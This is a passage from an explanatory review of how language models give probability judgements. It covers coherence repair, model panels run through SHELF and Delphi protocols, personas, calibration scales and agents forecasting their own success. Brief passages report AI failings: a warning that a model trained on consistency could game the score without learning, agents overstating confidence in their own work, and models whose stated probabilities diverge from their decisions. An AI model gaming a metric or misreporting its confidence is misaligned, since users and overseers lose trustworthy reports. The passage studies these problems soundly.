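The gain is real but tiny, and a user who only wants the probability of the event may not benefit. Moving that forecast from 0.6 to 0.55 improves it on average only if the event's true probability is below 57.5%. If the event happens, the forecast's squared error rises from 0.16 to 0.2025. If the model judged the event well and its negation badly, the repair mixes a good estimate with a bad one.

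That may be why negation repair worsened the Brier score from 0.185 to 0.204. ArbitrageForecaster returns only the repaired answer to the original question, so the guarantee does not apply to its score. Paleka and colleagues did not establish the cause, and they conclude that repair does not reliably improve accuracy.

Paraphrase and expected-evidence repair lowered the Brier score by about 0.01. But both combine several answers from the model, and averaging several direct answers might have done as well. The experiment did not test this.

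Dragonevskiy found the opposite for both kinds of repair. Moving a small model's answers to the nearest coherent ones, without any training, raised accuracy on negation pairs from 52.7% to 61.2% and lowered it on paraphrases from 50.0% to 46.8%. The model's original accuracy was close to chance, and the questions were about facts instead of future events. Still, the two studies' results conflict, so nobody can assume that a given repair will improve accuracy without testing it on questions with known outcomes.

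### Do answers agree only because the model can see them?

Asking gpt-oss-120b about all 14 events at once removed nearly all the incoherence, but this may reflect better arithmetic rather than better forecasting. A model that has just written 0.35 for an event can get 0.65 for its complement by subtraction, without considering the complement. If 0.35 is a poor forecast, 0.65 is equally poor, but a consistency check can no longer detect the error because the two sum to 1.

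Andrews and Sarkar interpret the result more hopefully, as a sign that models can forecast more coherently when they reason about related events together. They report the profit for the joint queries but not the Brier score, so their tests can't show whether this interpretation is right. The results for pairs fit the arithmetic explanation somewhat better, since adding a second event helped when a simple subtraction linked it to the first and hurt when it didn't.

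Asking about each claim separately can also reveal information that asking about them together would hide. Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, describe a model that gives 60% to the claim that someone was born in 1980 and, in another session, 60% to the claim that the same person was born in 1990. They suggest that a model with little knowledge of a subject tends to accept whatever claim the prompt contains. On trivia questions, Qwen3-8B's total confidence in ten candidate answers, judged one at a time, was typically higher when the model had answered the question wrongly. If the model had seen all ten candidates together, it could have made its probabilities add up to 100%, and the total would no longer have indicated a likely error.

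Asking for each probability separately therefore makes sense when the purpose is to test a model. Someone who needs a usable set of probabilities, such as one for each range a stock's return could fall in, can ask for them together, but their consistency with each other is not evidence that they are right.

### Training models to be coherent

If models give incoherent answers because their training doesn't discourage incoherence, developers could change the training. Andrews proposes generating events with known logical relations, asking a model for their probabilities, and penalizing it by the profit a bettor could guarantee by betting against those probabilities. This doesn't require known outcomes or human ratings, so developers could produce as many examples as they like. Andrews and Sarkar similarly suggest rewarding a model for a whole set of related answers instead of one answer at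 a time.

The danger, as Paleka and colleagues warn, is that a model could learn to exploit a consistency score without learning anything about the world.

Dragonevskiy's experiments show that training a model to be consistent can make it less accurate. The first trained Qwen2.5-1.5B to answer factual questions while penalizing it for the profit an ideal bettor could make against its probabilities. The median profit on negation pairs fell from 0.237 to 0.003, but in two of the four runs, the model's accuracy on chains of comparisons fell to chance. Some of the failed models gave 0.5 to everything, and others gave extreme answers that agreed with each other but not with the facts.

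Adding a penalty based on the Brier score for statements whose truth was known mostly prevented this. Eight of ten runs remained stable, and accuracy on new facts averaged 84.8%, compared with 83.2% for models trained on facts alone. That difference is well within the variation between runs, so training for coherence did not reduce accuracy or clearly improve it. The same settings worked less well on a model with 7 billion parameters, where accuracy on facts fell nearly to chance in one of four runs.

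Training on outcomes may improve coherence as a side effect. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters on about 50,000 forecasting questions generated from news articles. The training rewarded accuracy and well-judged probabilities but not consistency, yet the model became more consistent on Paleka and colleagues' checks for long-term forecasts, as well as more accurate and better calibrated. Outcomes take longer to collect than logical relations, but training on them penalizes a model for forecasts that are coherent and wrong. Adding a coherence penalty to outcome training seems sensible for forecasts about the distant future, where outcomes are unavailable, although none of these experiments tested whether the penalty improves forecasts beyond what training on outcomes achieves.

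## What happens when models go through a whole protocol?

Language models can complete a whole protocol and give sensible-looking estimates, but there is little evidence that the full sequence beats asking a well-informed model once. Giving a model relevant evidence usually helps. Expert personas add almost nothing, and feedback between panelists helps a little when the panel mixes different models. When every panelist is a copy of the same model, feedback mostly makes them agree without making them more accurate.

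### Ten models in a SHELF exercise

In summer 2025, a researcher asked ten models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the questions that SHELF facilitators ask human experts. The models estimated the length of the largest living giant squid and the percentage by which UK mortality would fall if fine-particle air pollution dropped to World Health Organization guidelines. The researcher told them to use only a supplied evidence dossier. Each model answered each question five times.

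All ten models gave coherent first judgments and justified them. But when they had to check and revise those judgments, about half sometimes changed their numbers in ways that contradicted their own reasoning, and one did so consistently. For example, a model might write that an upper limit is too low and then lower it.

The verifying stage of the SRI interview relies on experts having an opinion they can compare the number with. A model may have no settled opinion beyond the text it has just written, or it may treat the request to check its answer as a hint to change it. Either would explain the bad revisions, though the trial did not test for a cause. A cautious user could keep the first answer and accept a revision only if it moves in the direction the model's explanation supports.

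The trial can't show whether SHELF makes models more accurate, because it covered only two quantities and didn't include direct prompting for comparison. The models' final median estimates for the squid ranged from about 12 to 18 meters. Nobody knows the true figure, so we can't tell which model did best or whether the revisions made the estimates less accurate. Testing the models on quantities with known answers would settle both questions with little effort.

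### How Scalable Delphi works

*Scalable Delphi* automates the Delphi method, with models as both the experts and the mediator. A typical panel has five members, all copies of one model, and works as follows:

1. **Assign personas.** For cybersecurity questions, they include a malware analyst, a former intelligence officer and a compliance officer.
2. **Estimate independently.** Each panelist reads the same evidence and gives an estimate, a plausible range and a written rationale.
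3. **Summarize.** The mediator reports the spread of the estimates and the main arguments for higher and lower values, without attributing them to anyone.
4. **Revise.** Each panelist reads the summary, then changes or confirms its estimate and explains why.
5. **Combine.** The result is the mean or median of the final estimates.

A study that used GPT-5.1 to assess ransomware risk took 11 minutes and cost about $11, whereas a human Delphi study typically takes three to four months.

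### Tests against known success rates

The method is meant for quantities that nobody can observe, so the researchers first tested it on quantities with known values. They used three cybersecurity benchmarks with published success rates for AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks using software tools. The researchers removed one agent's result and had the panel estimate it from the others. Across the three benchmarks, the estimates from GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 correlated with the true rates at 0.91 to 0.98.

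A high correlation means that the estimates rise and fall with the true values, but they can still be wrong. Suppose three agents solve 20%, 40% and 60% of their tasks, and a panel estimates 40%, 60% and 80%. The correlation is 1, but every estimate is 20 percentage points too high. The panel is badly calibrated, because the agent it expects to solve 40% of its tasks solves only 20%.

The real panels did well on both measures. Their average error was 4.5 to 6.1 points, compared with 12.3 to 20 points for predicting the average of the other agents. In groups of similar estimates, the average estimate was typically within 1.6 to 4.1 points of the group's average true rate. The panelists' plausible ranges were less reliable and contained the true rate only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark.

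Part of the correlation on one benchmark, BountyBench, arises because agents are much better at fixing security flaws than at finding them. Just predicting the average for each type of task gives a correlation of 0.79. Within a single type of task, the panels' correlation averaged 0.71.

The correlations within task types depended heavily on the evidence supplied. They were 0.30, −0.22 and −0.40 when the names of the agents and benchmarks were hidden, and 0.71, 0.97 and 0.92 when names and descriptions were supplied. Most of the gain came from the agents' names, which let the panelists reason that GPT-4o, for example, is probably weaker than Claude 4.5 Sonnet. The negative values are unsurprising because removing the best agent lowers the average of the rest, so a panel that guesses near that average gives its lowest estimate to the best agent.

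When the researchers asked for the scores on one benchmark without supplying any other results, the average errors were 13.4 and 18.9 points, about three to four times as large as with those results, so the models were not simply remembering published scores.

These tests used a single round of five personas, with no summary or revision, so the correlations of 0.91 to 0.98 aren't evidence that feedback works. The researchers also didn't ask the same model for one plain estimate from the same evidence, which might have done just as well.

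### Agreement with human panels

The researchers ran the full procedure, with feedback, only on questions without known answers, and compared the results with those of human experts. An earlier study had asked two panels of experts how likely an attempt to develop malware is to succeed with help from AI models of different abilities. The panels differed by an average of 16.6 points. GPT-5.1 differed from one of them by 5.0 points and Opus 4.1 by 12.8. Because the panels disagreed so much, a model's closeness to one of them is weak evidence of its accuracy.

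In the ransomware study, the models stayed close to the human medians for probabilities but not for counts. The experts started from a figure of 10 criminal groups and estimated how many there would be with access to very capable AI. The human median was 30, GPT-5.1's was 27 and Opus 4.1's was 175.

Both models estimated that the ice sheets would add about 65 millimeters to sea level by 2050 under strong warming, roughly half the human median of 120. For 2300, the two models' medians differed from each other by a factor of 2.6.

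The researchers also gave GPT-5.1 observations published after the human sea-level study. The panel's medians fell by 11% to 28%, which shows that the panel responds to new evidence, but not whether it responds by the right amount. The observations covered only two to five years and were close to the existing trend, yet the estimate for 2300 under strong warming fell from 1,178 to 941 millimeters.

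### Do personas matter?

Replacing the five security experts with five identical "superforecasters" changed the malware estimates by an average of 3.0 points for GPT-5.1 and 1.9 for Opus 4.1. In the ransomware study, first-round estimates differed by 2.4 points between personas on the same model and by 4.8 points between models given the same persona, so the choice of model had a larger effect than the persona. Neither result shows which estimates were more accurate.

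In *Prompting for Policy*, Iadisernia and Camassa (2025) tested whether personas affect the accuracy of GPT-4o's forecasts. They gave the model 2,368 economist personas and had each one answer 50 rounds of the European Central Bank's quarterly survey of professional forecasters. They also collected 100 forecasts per round without a persona. Average errors with and without personas differed by 0.01 percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

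The 2,368 personas also barely disagreed. Their forecasts of the next year's inflation had a typical standard deviation of 0.04 points, compared with 0.24 for the human forecasters. One reason may be that every prompt contained the same economic data, including past medians from the human survey.

Some evidence does favor personas. Iadisernia and Camassa cite a study of the equivalent American survey in which removing detailed personas made forecasts less accurate. On other kinds of tasks, *Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) found that expert personas usually helped or made no significant difference. However, irrelevant details in a persona could lower performance by almost 30 percentage points, so an elaborate biography carries some risk for little expected gain.

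### Why copies of one model add so little

Averaging a model's answers reduces random error but not errors that all the answers share. If the true value is 1,000 and a model answers 9,000, 10,000 and 11,000, the average is ten times the true value.

Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, measured how much of the error is shared. Fifteen open-weight models answered 529 rough estimation questions about 350 times each. For the typical model, 90.6% of the variance in its errors came from mistakes common to all its answers to a question. The number of independent answers that a team of N copies is worth is:

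N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the shared part of the variance. With ρ = 0.906, a team of N = 30 copies is equivalent to 1.1 independent answers. The error of teams this size was a median of 1.7% lower than a single copy's. If the answers had shared no error, it would have been 74% to 79% lower. The models were fairly small and had their reasoning modes switched off, so the figures may differ for the best current models.

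Three rounds of debate between the copies reduced the disagreement within a team by 93% but reduced their shared error by only about 1%. Copies that revised their answers without seeing the others' answers improved at least as much as those that debated.

### What feedback does in a mixed panel

Feedback seems to help more when the panelists are different models. In *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, Schneider and Schramm (2025) had groups of three models forecast 202 questions from Metaculus, read each other's forecasts and reasoning, and forecast again. Each group contained either GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, or three copies of one of them. They scored the forecasts by log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to what happened, where lower is better.

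| Group | Background information | Log loss before feedback | Log loss after feedback | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three different models | Same for all | 0.501 | 0.481 | 0.017 |
| Three different models | Divided among them | 0.475 | 0.453 | 0.18 |
| Three copies | Same for all | 0.525 | 0.545 | 0.14 |
| Three copies | Divided among them | 0.517 | 0.525 | 0.72 |

Both scores use the median of the group's three forecasts, so the gain does not come from averaging. A second attempt alone doesn't explain it either, because the copies also made a second attempt and did not improve. But the gain is only about 4%, and correcting for the four tests would raise its p-value to about 0.07.

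*The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas, 2026) found the same pattern with three small models that discussed each question in short chat messages until they agreed. The models estimated the number of disks in a jar from a photograph, and a mixed group's agreed answer was more accurate than the average of its members' first answers. Discussion did not help groups made up of copies of one model. Showing the models only each other's numbers helped, but less than a conversation did.

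The researchers also had mixed groups forecast 44 results at the 2026 World Cup. The discussion groups beat the independent forecasts on 31 of them (p = 0.0016). The paper also gives far smaller p-values, but those overstate the evidence because they come from comparing thousands of random resamples of the same forecasts.

Even so, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite alone forecast the World Cup better than the groups did. The best single model beat the mixed group in three of the paper's four tasks, though not the same model each time. Similarly, none of the mixtures that Fortuna and Bertalanič tried was significantly better than a team of copies of its most accurate member. A mixed panel is therefore most useful when nobody knows which model is best for the question.

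Feedback can also spread a mistake. In the ransomware study, the evidence stated that 30% of victims pay and that their average payment is $550,000. The question about the average ransom did not specify whether it covered all victims or only those who pay. The human experts assumed it meant only those who pay. Four of the five panelists in each model panel instead multiplied the two figures and started from $165,000.

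In the Opus panel, the fifth panelist first estimated $575,000. After the mediator's summary reported a mean of $254,000 and one notably high estimate, the panelist cut its figure to $275,000. This brought the panel closer to agreement but removed the only answer that fit the intended question. Once the researchers reworded the question, every panelist's estimate for the least capable AI was within 6% of $550,000. The original question would have failed the clairvoyant test, a problem that had to be fixed in the structuring stage rather than through another round of feedback.

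### Giving panelists different evidence

If copies of a model agree because they have the same information, another remedy is to give them different documents. Li, Tao and colleagues (2026) tried this with three copies of GPT-5.4-mini in *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts*. All three received the most relevant half of the documents, and software divided the rest among them. After making a first forecast, each copy read the others' arguments and cited documents, but not their probabilities. The table shows results on 250 Polymarket questions, before a final statistical correction.

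| Method | Brier score |
|---|---|
| One model, reasoning step by step | 0.206 |
| One model, superforecaster prompt | 0.194 |
| Three copies, same documents, sharing arguments and probabilities | 0.182 |
| Three copies, same documents, sharing arguments only | 0.165 |
| Three copies, divided documents, no feedback | 0.170 |
| Three copies, divided documents, sharing probabilities only | 0.169 |
| Three copies, divided documents, sharing arguments only | 0.165 |

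This is the clearest case of a Delphi-like panel beating a single answer, although the panelists' prompt also asked for a base rate, which may explain some of the difference. The feedback round contributed little. With divided documents, it improved the score only from 0.170 to 0.165, which could be chance.

Li and colleagues attribute most of the gain to dividing the evidence. On these questions, however, hiding the probabilities worked equally well when all three copies had read every document. Dividing the documents did improve the result further on a second set of 231 questions, from 0.243 to 0.221. A Delphi mediator normally reports the panel's average, so leaving that number out of the feedback is a simple change worth testing in other systems.

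The gains are also less impressive than they look beside the single-model scores, because both single-model methods in the table did worse than a constant forecast. Only 23.2% of the events happened, and forecasting 23.2% every time would have scored 0.178, though no forecaster would have known the exact share in advance.

### Is agreement among models evidence?

The main objection to a panel of personas is that its members share the same knowledge and errors. Human experts who reach similar estimates have usually learned from different cases, but five personas are closer to one expert answering five times. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence that the answer is right, and it is even weaker evidence after feedback.

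Panels can also agree on questions that have no right answer. In *PSI-Delphi*, Khan and Prithula asked Gemini 3 Pro, ChatGPT 5.2 and DeepSeek V3 to score six things in education, including students, data and institutions, from 5 to 10 on how strongly they deserve protection. After one round of feedback, all three models gave the same score for four of the six.

The models' written explanations suggest that the researchers recorded one model's first scores in the wrong order. That model had apparently given institutions 7 and data 6, but the table shows 5 and 7. The averages in the feedback were therefore also wrong. The model then changed its scores to 5.5 for institutions and 8 for data, reversing its ranking to match the panel's. The statistical tests of agreement could not reveal the recording error or the reversal.

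Defenders of model panels can reply that researchers can mix models in a panel and test it on questions with known answers, but mixing helps less than it might seem because different models often make the same mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the forecasting errors of different models have an average correlation of 0.77. By the formula above, three such models are worth about 1.2 independent forecasters. (The paper gives 1.3, which is the limit as the number of models grows.) In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026), a study of 113 Metaculus questions, the best groups combined accurate models that tended to make different errors.

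Questions with known answers can show which models to trust. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, used 160 older questions to set weights for 15 models, much as Cooke's method weights human experts. On 94 newer questions, the weighted combination beat simple averaging and every individual model, though prediction markets were substantially more accurate than the models.

As with Cooke's seed questions, the test questions have to resemble the real ones. Estimating one AI agent's success rate from a table of similar agents is much easier than estimating how much ice will melt by 2300. When nobody can check the answer, disagreement between models is at least a warning that the estimate is uncertain. In the ransomware study, feedback reduced the average difference between personas on the same model from 2.4 points to 0.5, but the difference between models only fell from 4.8 to 4.4. *Scalable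 Delphi* therefore treats the first-round spread and the gap between models as better signs of uncertainty than the panel's final agreement.

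## Do these methods help a model judge its own answers?

Some of these methods help a little, but models remain overconfident about their own work in nearly every test. The clearest improvement came from telling a model to look for bugs in finished code, which reduced its overconfidence by 13 to 15 percentage points, but its confidence was still 20 to 40 points too high.

### Two kinds of self-assessment

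A model can estimate the probability that an answer it has given is right, or that it will succeed at a task it has not started. The second estimate is harder in one respect, because the model has no answer to check and must rely on whatever information it has about its own abilities.

Researchers score both kinds in the same ways. Overconfidence is the average stated probability minus the actual success rate. To compute calibration error, researchers group answers by confidence and average the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. AUROC, which measures ranking, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

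Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 questions right. If it states 90% confidence in every answer, it is overconfident by 20 points and its AUROC is 0.5. If it states 95% for every right answer and 85% for every wrong one, it is overconfident by 22 points, but its AUROC is 1. The second set of ratings is far more useful, because a user can send every answer marked 85% to a human reviewer.

Recent models are still miscalibrated. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, collected confidence ratings on 8,000 text questions and 1,000 questions with images. Claude Sonnet 5 was the best calibrated, but its confidence on the image questions was 10.1 points above its accuracy. The largest gap for any model was 59.6 points.

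Even miscalibrated confidence ratings can reduce the number of answers an auditor has to check to estimate a model's accuracy. The auditor groups the answers by confidence, checks a random sample from each group, and weights the results by group size. The ratings help as long as the groups differ in accuracy. With 200 checked answers, the estimate of GPT-5.5's accuracy was typically off by 2.46 points. A simple random sample of 200 would be off by about 2.8, so the ratings helped only slightly.

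### The same answer can get very different scores

*Same Answer, Different Confidence* shows how much a measurement can depend on procedure. The researchers took answers from five small open-weight models, each on four sets of questions. They kept each answer and its stated confidence fixed and changed only the text that came before the answer when they calculated its token probabilities.

The token score averaged 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally asked for a guess and a probability. The average calibration error was almost the same, at 0.309 and 0.308, because the scores were mostly too low in the first case and too high in the second. The AUROC rose from 0.568 to 0.757.

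The stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.702, so it ranked answers better than the token score in the first comparison and worse in the second. The gap in calibration error between the two kinds of confidence changed by an average of 0.287, which is about as large as the gap itself. Most of the change came from the instruction in the prompt, even when it didn't mention confidence.

Stated confidence was also unstable when the researchers supplied the answer. Some trivia questions accept several forms of the same answer, for example "UK" and "Britain". Models gave the standard form 11.4 points more confidence than an accepted alternative, about twice the 5.6-point gap between a right answer and a plausible wrong one. They also slightly preferred their own wrong answers to other models' wrong answers. These models did not reason before answering, and stronger models may do better.

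### Does the rating scale matter?

Models asked for a rating from 0 to 100 use very few of the available numbers. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) gave six models questions on general knowledge, mathematics and common misconceptions. For every model, three values made up at least 78% of the ratings. Dai and Wang then tried shorter scales and converted the ratings to probabilities, so 19 out of 20 became 0.95.

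| Model | Most common rating out of 100 (share of answers) | Accuracy at that rating | Calibration error, 0–100 | Calibration error, 0–20 | Calibration error, 0–5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95 (42%) | 85% | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90 (36%) | 79% | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 90 (39%) | 76% | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| Qwen3-235B | 95 (51%) | 83% | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.15 |
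| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 (68%) | 79% | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| Qwen3-30B | 100 (56%) | 71% | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.19 |

The 0–20 scale had the lowest calibration error for every model, but much of the gain may come from how Dai and Wang calculated the error. The usual method sorts ratings into ten groups of equal width, and most ratings land in the top one or two. With this method, GPT-5.2's error on the general knowledge questions was 0.082 on the 0–100 scale and 0.054 on the 0–20 scale. When they used groups with equal numbers of answers instead, the errors were 0.051 and 0.048.

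The 0–20 scale also scored higher, by 0.03 to 0.08, on Dai and Wang's preferred measure of how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, where 1 is ideal. But some of their figures are inconsistent. Gemini was right on 79% of the questions it rated 100, its most common rating, and on 78% of all questions, so a rating of 100 gave almost no information about whether an answer was right. With so many ties, its AUROC could be at most about 0.6, yet the paper reports 0.79. Counting ties differently might explain this, but the discrepancy makes the result for the 0–20 scale less certain.

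Unusual scales made ratings worse. When the scale ran from 60 to 100, with 60 meaning no confidence, ratings stayed near the top and became less informative. On a scale from 3 to 38, 9% to 21% of ratings fell well outside the permitted range, and more than half were still multiples of five. Jhang's unusual scales had also made answers less accurate. A developer can try a 0–20 scale at no extra cost but has little reason to try a more unusual one.

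### Rival answers, reasoning and ranges of probability

A single probability may not show how much the model knows. A forecaster might give 50% to a fair coin landing heads and also to an unfamiliar team winning a match, but would be much surer of the first number. Imprecise probability, a branch of probability theory, represents this difference with a range that runs from the smallest value the forecaster finds plausible (the lower probability) to the largest (the upper probability).

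Yang, Muandet and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing LLM's Higher-order Uncertainty via Imprecise Probabilities*, asked models for a probability range for each candidate answer. The lower ends of these ranges can add up to at most 1, and the paper uses the shortfall from 1 as a measure of the model's ignorance. If a model gives each of two answers a range of 0.45 to 0.55, the shortfall is 0.1. If it gives each a range of 0.1 to 0.9, the shortfall is 0.8. A model asked for single probabilities might give 0.5 for each answer in both cases.

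In a controlled test, GPT-5-mini had to infer a rule for scrambling letters from up to 80 examples. As it saw more examples, its errors and its measured ignorance both fell, but its ordinary stated confidence did not reflect the improvement.

Yang and colleagues also compared ranges with a plain request for confidence and with several protocol-like steps. They used 200 questions from each of three sets, with five repetitions. The table gives the average AUROC across the three sets.

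| Way of asking | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request for confidence | 0.797 | 0.697 |
| Reasoning before the rating | 0.799 | 0.645 |
| Naming the four likeliest answers | 0.802 | 0.713 |
| Judging rival answers separately, then rescaling | 0.598 | 0.605 |
| Lower and upper probabilities from one request | 0.801 | 0.743 |
| Lowest and highest probability from five requests | 0.816 | 0.681 |

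Most of these steps made no meaningful difference for GPT-5. For Gemini, using ranges helped, but reasoning first hurt. Reasoning first may have hurt because writing an argument for an answer makes a model more confident in it, whether or not it is right, but the experiment did not test this.

The poor result for judging rival answers separately is surprising, because Wang and Stengel-Eskin designed that method to expose answers a model accepts too readily. But Yang and colleagues used only five samples per question, which probably left many answers with tied scores, so their result is a weak test of the method.

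The gain from ranges is promising but narrow. The AUROC results show that the ranges help identify wrong answers, but AUROC does not measure whether the ranges contain the right probabilities. The method also makes the model consider several candidates at once, which may explain part of its advantage over the plain request.

### Can an agent predict whether it will succeed?

Agents may spend hours on a task, so a reliable forecast of success would help a user decide whether to delegate it. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked Llama, GPT and Claude models to predict their success on 1,140 short programming tasks. All were overconfident, although most ranked the tasks better than chance. Newer Claude models did better than older ones, but the Llama and GPT families showed no such trend.

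Smaller models are still overconfident. In *Blind Spots* (2026), three open-weight models predicted their success on command-line tasks from the task descriptions alone. On the easier of two benchmarks, GLM-5.2 was overconfident by 13 points, Tmax-9B by 22 and Qwen3.5-9B by 38. On the harder one, all three lowered their predictions, but their success rates fell further, so the gaps grew by 2 to 3 points.

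*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) is the closest available test of listing evidence against an answer. Agents attempted 100 tasks that required changes to real software, and separate agents built on the same model then estimated the chance of success. Some saw only the task and the existing code, some reviewed the finished solution, and some reviewed it with instructions to find bugs before giving an estimate.

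| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Overconfidence before the attempt | 35 points | 77 points | 37 points |
| Overconfidence after ordinary review | 39 points | 55 points | 34 points |
| Overconfidence after searching for bugs | 26 points | 40 points | 20 points |
| Brier score before the attempt | 0.33 | 0.77 | 0.34 |
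| Brier score after ordinary review | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.36 |
| Brier score after searching for bugs | 0.31 | 0.51 | 0.26 |

In one case, an ordinary reviewer gave a plausible one-line change an 85% chance of working, but the change failed. The reviewer searching for bugs had given it 25% after noticing that a later step would discard the new field.

Searching for bugs did not always help models separate good solutions from bad ones. GPT-5.2-Codex lowered its estimates by 11 points on solutions that worked and 12 points on those that didn't, so subtracting a fixed amount from every estimate would have done as well. Gemini lowered its estimates by 18 points on failed solutions and 5 on working ones, and Claude by 16 and 8, but neither difference was statistically significant. The search also raised the cost per solution from $0.23 to $0.52. Kaddour and colleagues didn't test an ordinary review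 of the same length.

Even the best Brier score in the table, 0.26, is slightly worse than the 0.25 that a model would get by answering 50% every time.

More information did not reliably improve the estimates. For all three models, AUROC was slightly higher for estimates made before the attempt than for those made after an ordinary review, though with 100 tasks these differences could be due to chance. Claude's average estimate fell from 58% a quarter of the way through a task to 17% three quarters of the way through. But it fell by 46 points on attempts that succeeded and by 38 on those that failed, so a falling estimate did not indicate failure.

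Barkan and colleagues found a different pattern on another set of software tasks, where they asked for an estimate after every action. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident. Models with reasoning switched on did no better than those without it. The two studies used different prompts and models, so the direction of the drift probably depends on both.

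### Do models learn from their own record?

Barkan and colleagues gave models a chance to lower their expectations after failing earlier tasks. They offered each model nine programming contracts in a row, paying $1 for correct code and charging $1 for incorrect code. For each contract, the model estimated its probability of success, then accepted or declined, and it learned the result if it accepted. All the models could solve half of the tasks, and none could solve the other half.

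Every model's average probability estimate was still above 50% on the last contract. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from accepting most contracts to about half by the fifth, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed and made almost nothing.

Accepting every contract earns nothing on average, because the gains and losses cancel. Sonnet began to decline the contracts it was least confident about, using a ranking it already had. Its ability to tell easy tasks from hard ones did not improve. Experience can therefore improve a model's decisions without improving its ranking, provided that the model becomes more selective.

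This test closely resembles the protocol step of estimating a past success rate first, but the model received individual results and a running profit and was not asked to calculate its success rate. The prompt also included advice to treat past failures as a sign of overconfidence, and the test had no version without that advice.

Training can teach an agent more than a few examples in a prompt can. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026), researchers rewarded a 7-billion-parameter agent when its stated confidence matched the outcome of its tasks. The agent learned to recognize earlier which tasks it would fail, without becoming worse at the tasks. It did not clearly learn to tell a failing attempt from a successful one at the same task, which is what a user needs when deciding whether to stop an agent midway.

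### What do bets add?

Economists often use bets to elicit people's beliefs, since a bet gives them a reason to answer carefully. Todasco (2025), in *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy*, tried this with language models, using an invented currency. The models bet on other models' answers, so the results are only indirect evidence of how well a model judges its own.

Six models answered 100 mathematics and logic questions. Three others predicted which answers would be right, based on each question and a short description of the model answering it. They gave only a yes or no in half of the runs, and in the rest they also staked between 1 and 100,000 coins at even odds, from a starting balance of a million.

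Accuracy was 81.5% with bets and 79.1% without, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.089). The stakes themselves were informative:

| Stake in coins | Bets | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1–1,000 | 871 | 73.9% |
| 1,001–10,000 | 2,249 | 76.0% |
| 10,001–40,000 | 2,110 | 89.1% |
| More than 40,000 | 170 | 98.8% |

Part of this pattern may come from timing. The stakes on each round's 150 bets could not total more than the bettor's balance, so the average stake in the first round was at most 6,667 coins. By the last round, the average balance allowed more than four times as much. Accuracy also rose over the rounds, from 75% to 87%, as the bettors learned which models were weak. Large bets were more likely to come late, when bets of any size were more accurate. Timing alone can't explain a 99% success rate, but comparing bets within each round would be a fairer test.

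A stake is also hard to convert into a probability. At even odds, any bet on a prediction that is more than 50% likely to be right has a positive expected return. A bettor who cared only about the expected balance would bet the maximum on the surest predictions until the money ran out, so the models' intermediate stakes reflect caution as well as confidence. Because the comparison group gave no confidence ratings, the experiment can't show whether bets are more informative than stated percentages.

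Yang and colleagues used prices instead of stakes. They asked for the most a model would pay for a ticket worth $1 if a given answer was right, and required the prices for all the answers to add up to $1. The spread of these prices was the best of four measures at detecting questions with more than one correct answer, such as "Which country hosted the 2019 Cricket World Cup?" (England and Wales hosted it together). The prompt also told the model to consider other readings of the question, so the betting language may not fully explain this result.

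### Do models act on the probabilities they state?

A model might state a plausible probability that has no connection to anything else it does. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) developed two tests for such a connection in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*. They ran GPT-5 at two reasoning settings, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four medical tasks, with 200 cases each. In one session, the model gave the probability that a patient had a condition. In another, it saw the same case and chose to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer.

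The first test is sufficiency, which requires the stated probability to reflect all the information the model has that bears on the decision. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30% chance of having a condition, then diagnoses it in 20 of them and rules it out in the other 80. If half of the first group and a quarter of the second are ill, then 30 of the 100 are ill and the 30% is perfectly calibrated. But the patients the model diagnosed were twice as likely to be ill as the others, so it had information that the 30% didn't reflect.

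All 16 combinations of model and task failed this test. To measure how badly they failed, Yamin and colleagues checked how much better they could predict illness when they knew the model's choice as well as its stated probability. Prediction error fell by an average of about 5% for DeepSeek-R1 and for GPT-5 at high reasoning, 6% for GPT-5 at minimal reasoning, and 15% for Llama.

A model can fail without hiding its beliefs. For example, it could fail because it rounds both 27% and 33% to 30% while its choices still reflect the difference. Random variation between the two sessions could also make it fail.

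The second test is whether the model's choices follow its stated probability. As the probability of illness rises, the model should shift toward the choices that make more sense for an ill patient. Yamin and colleagues sorted the cases into five groups by stated probability, then searched for any set of preferences under which the choices would shift steadily in that direction. This way, they did not have to assume how bad the model considers a missed diagnosis or a false alarm.

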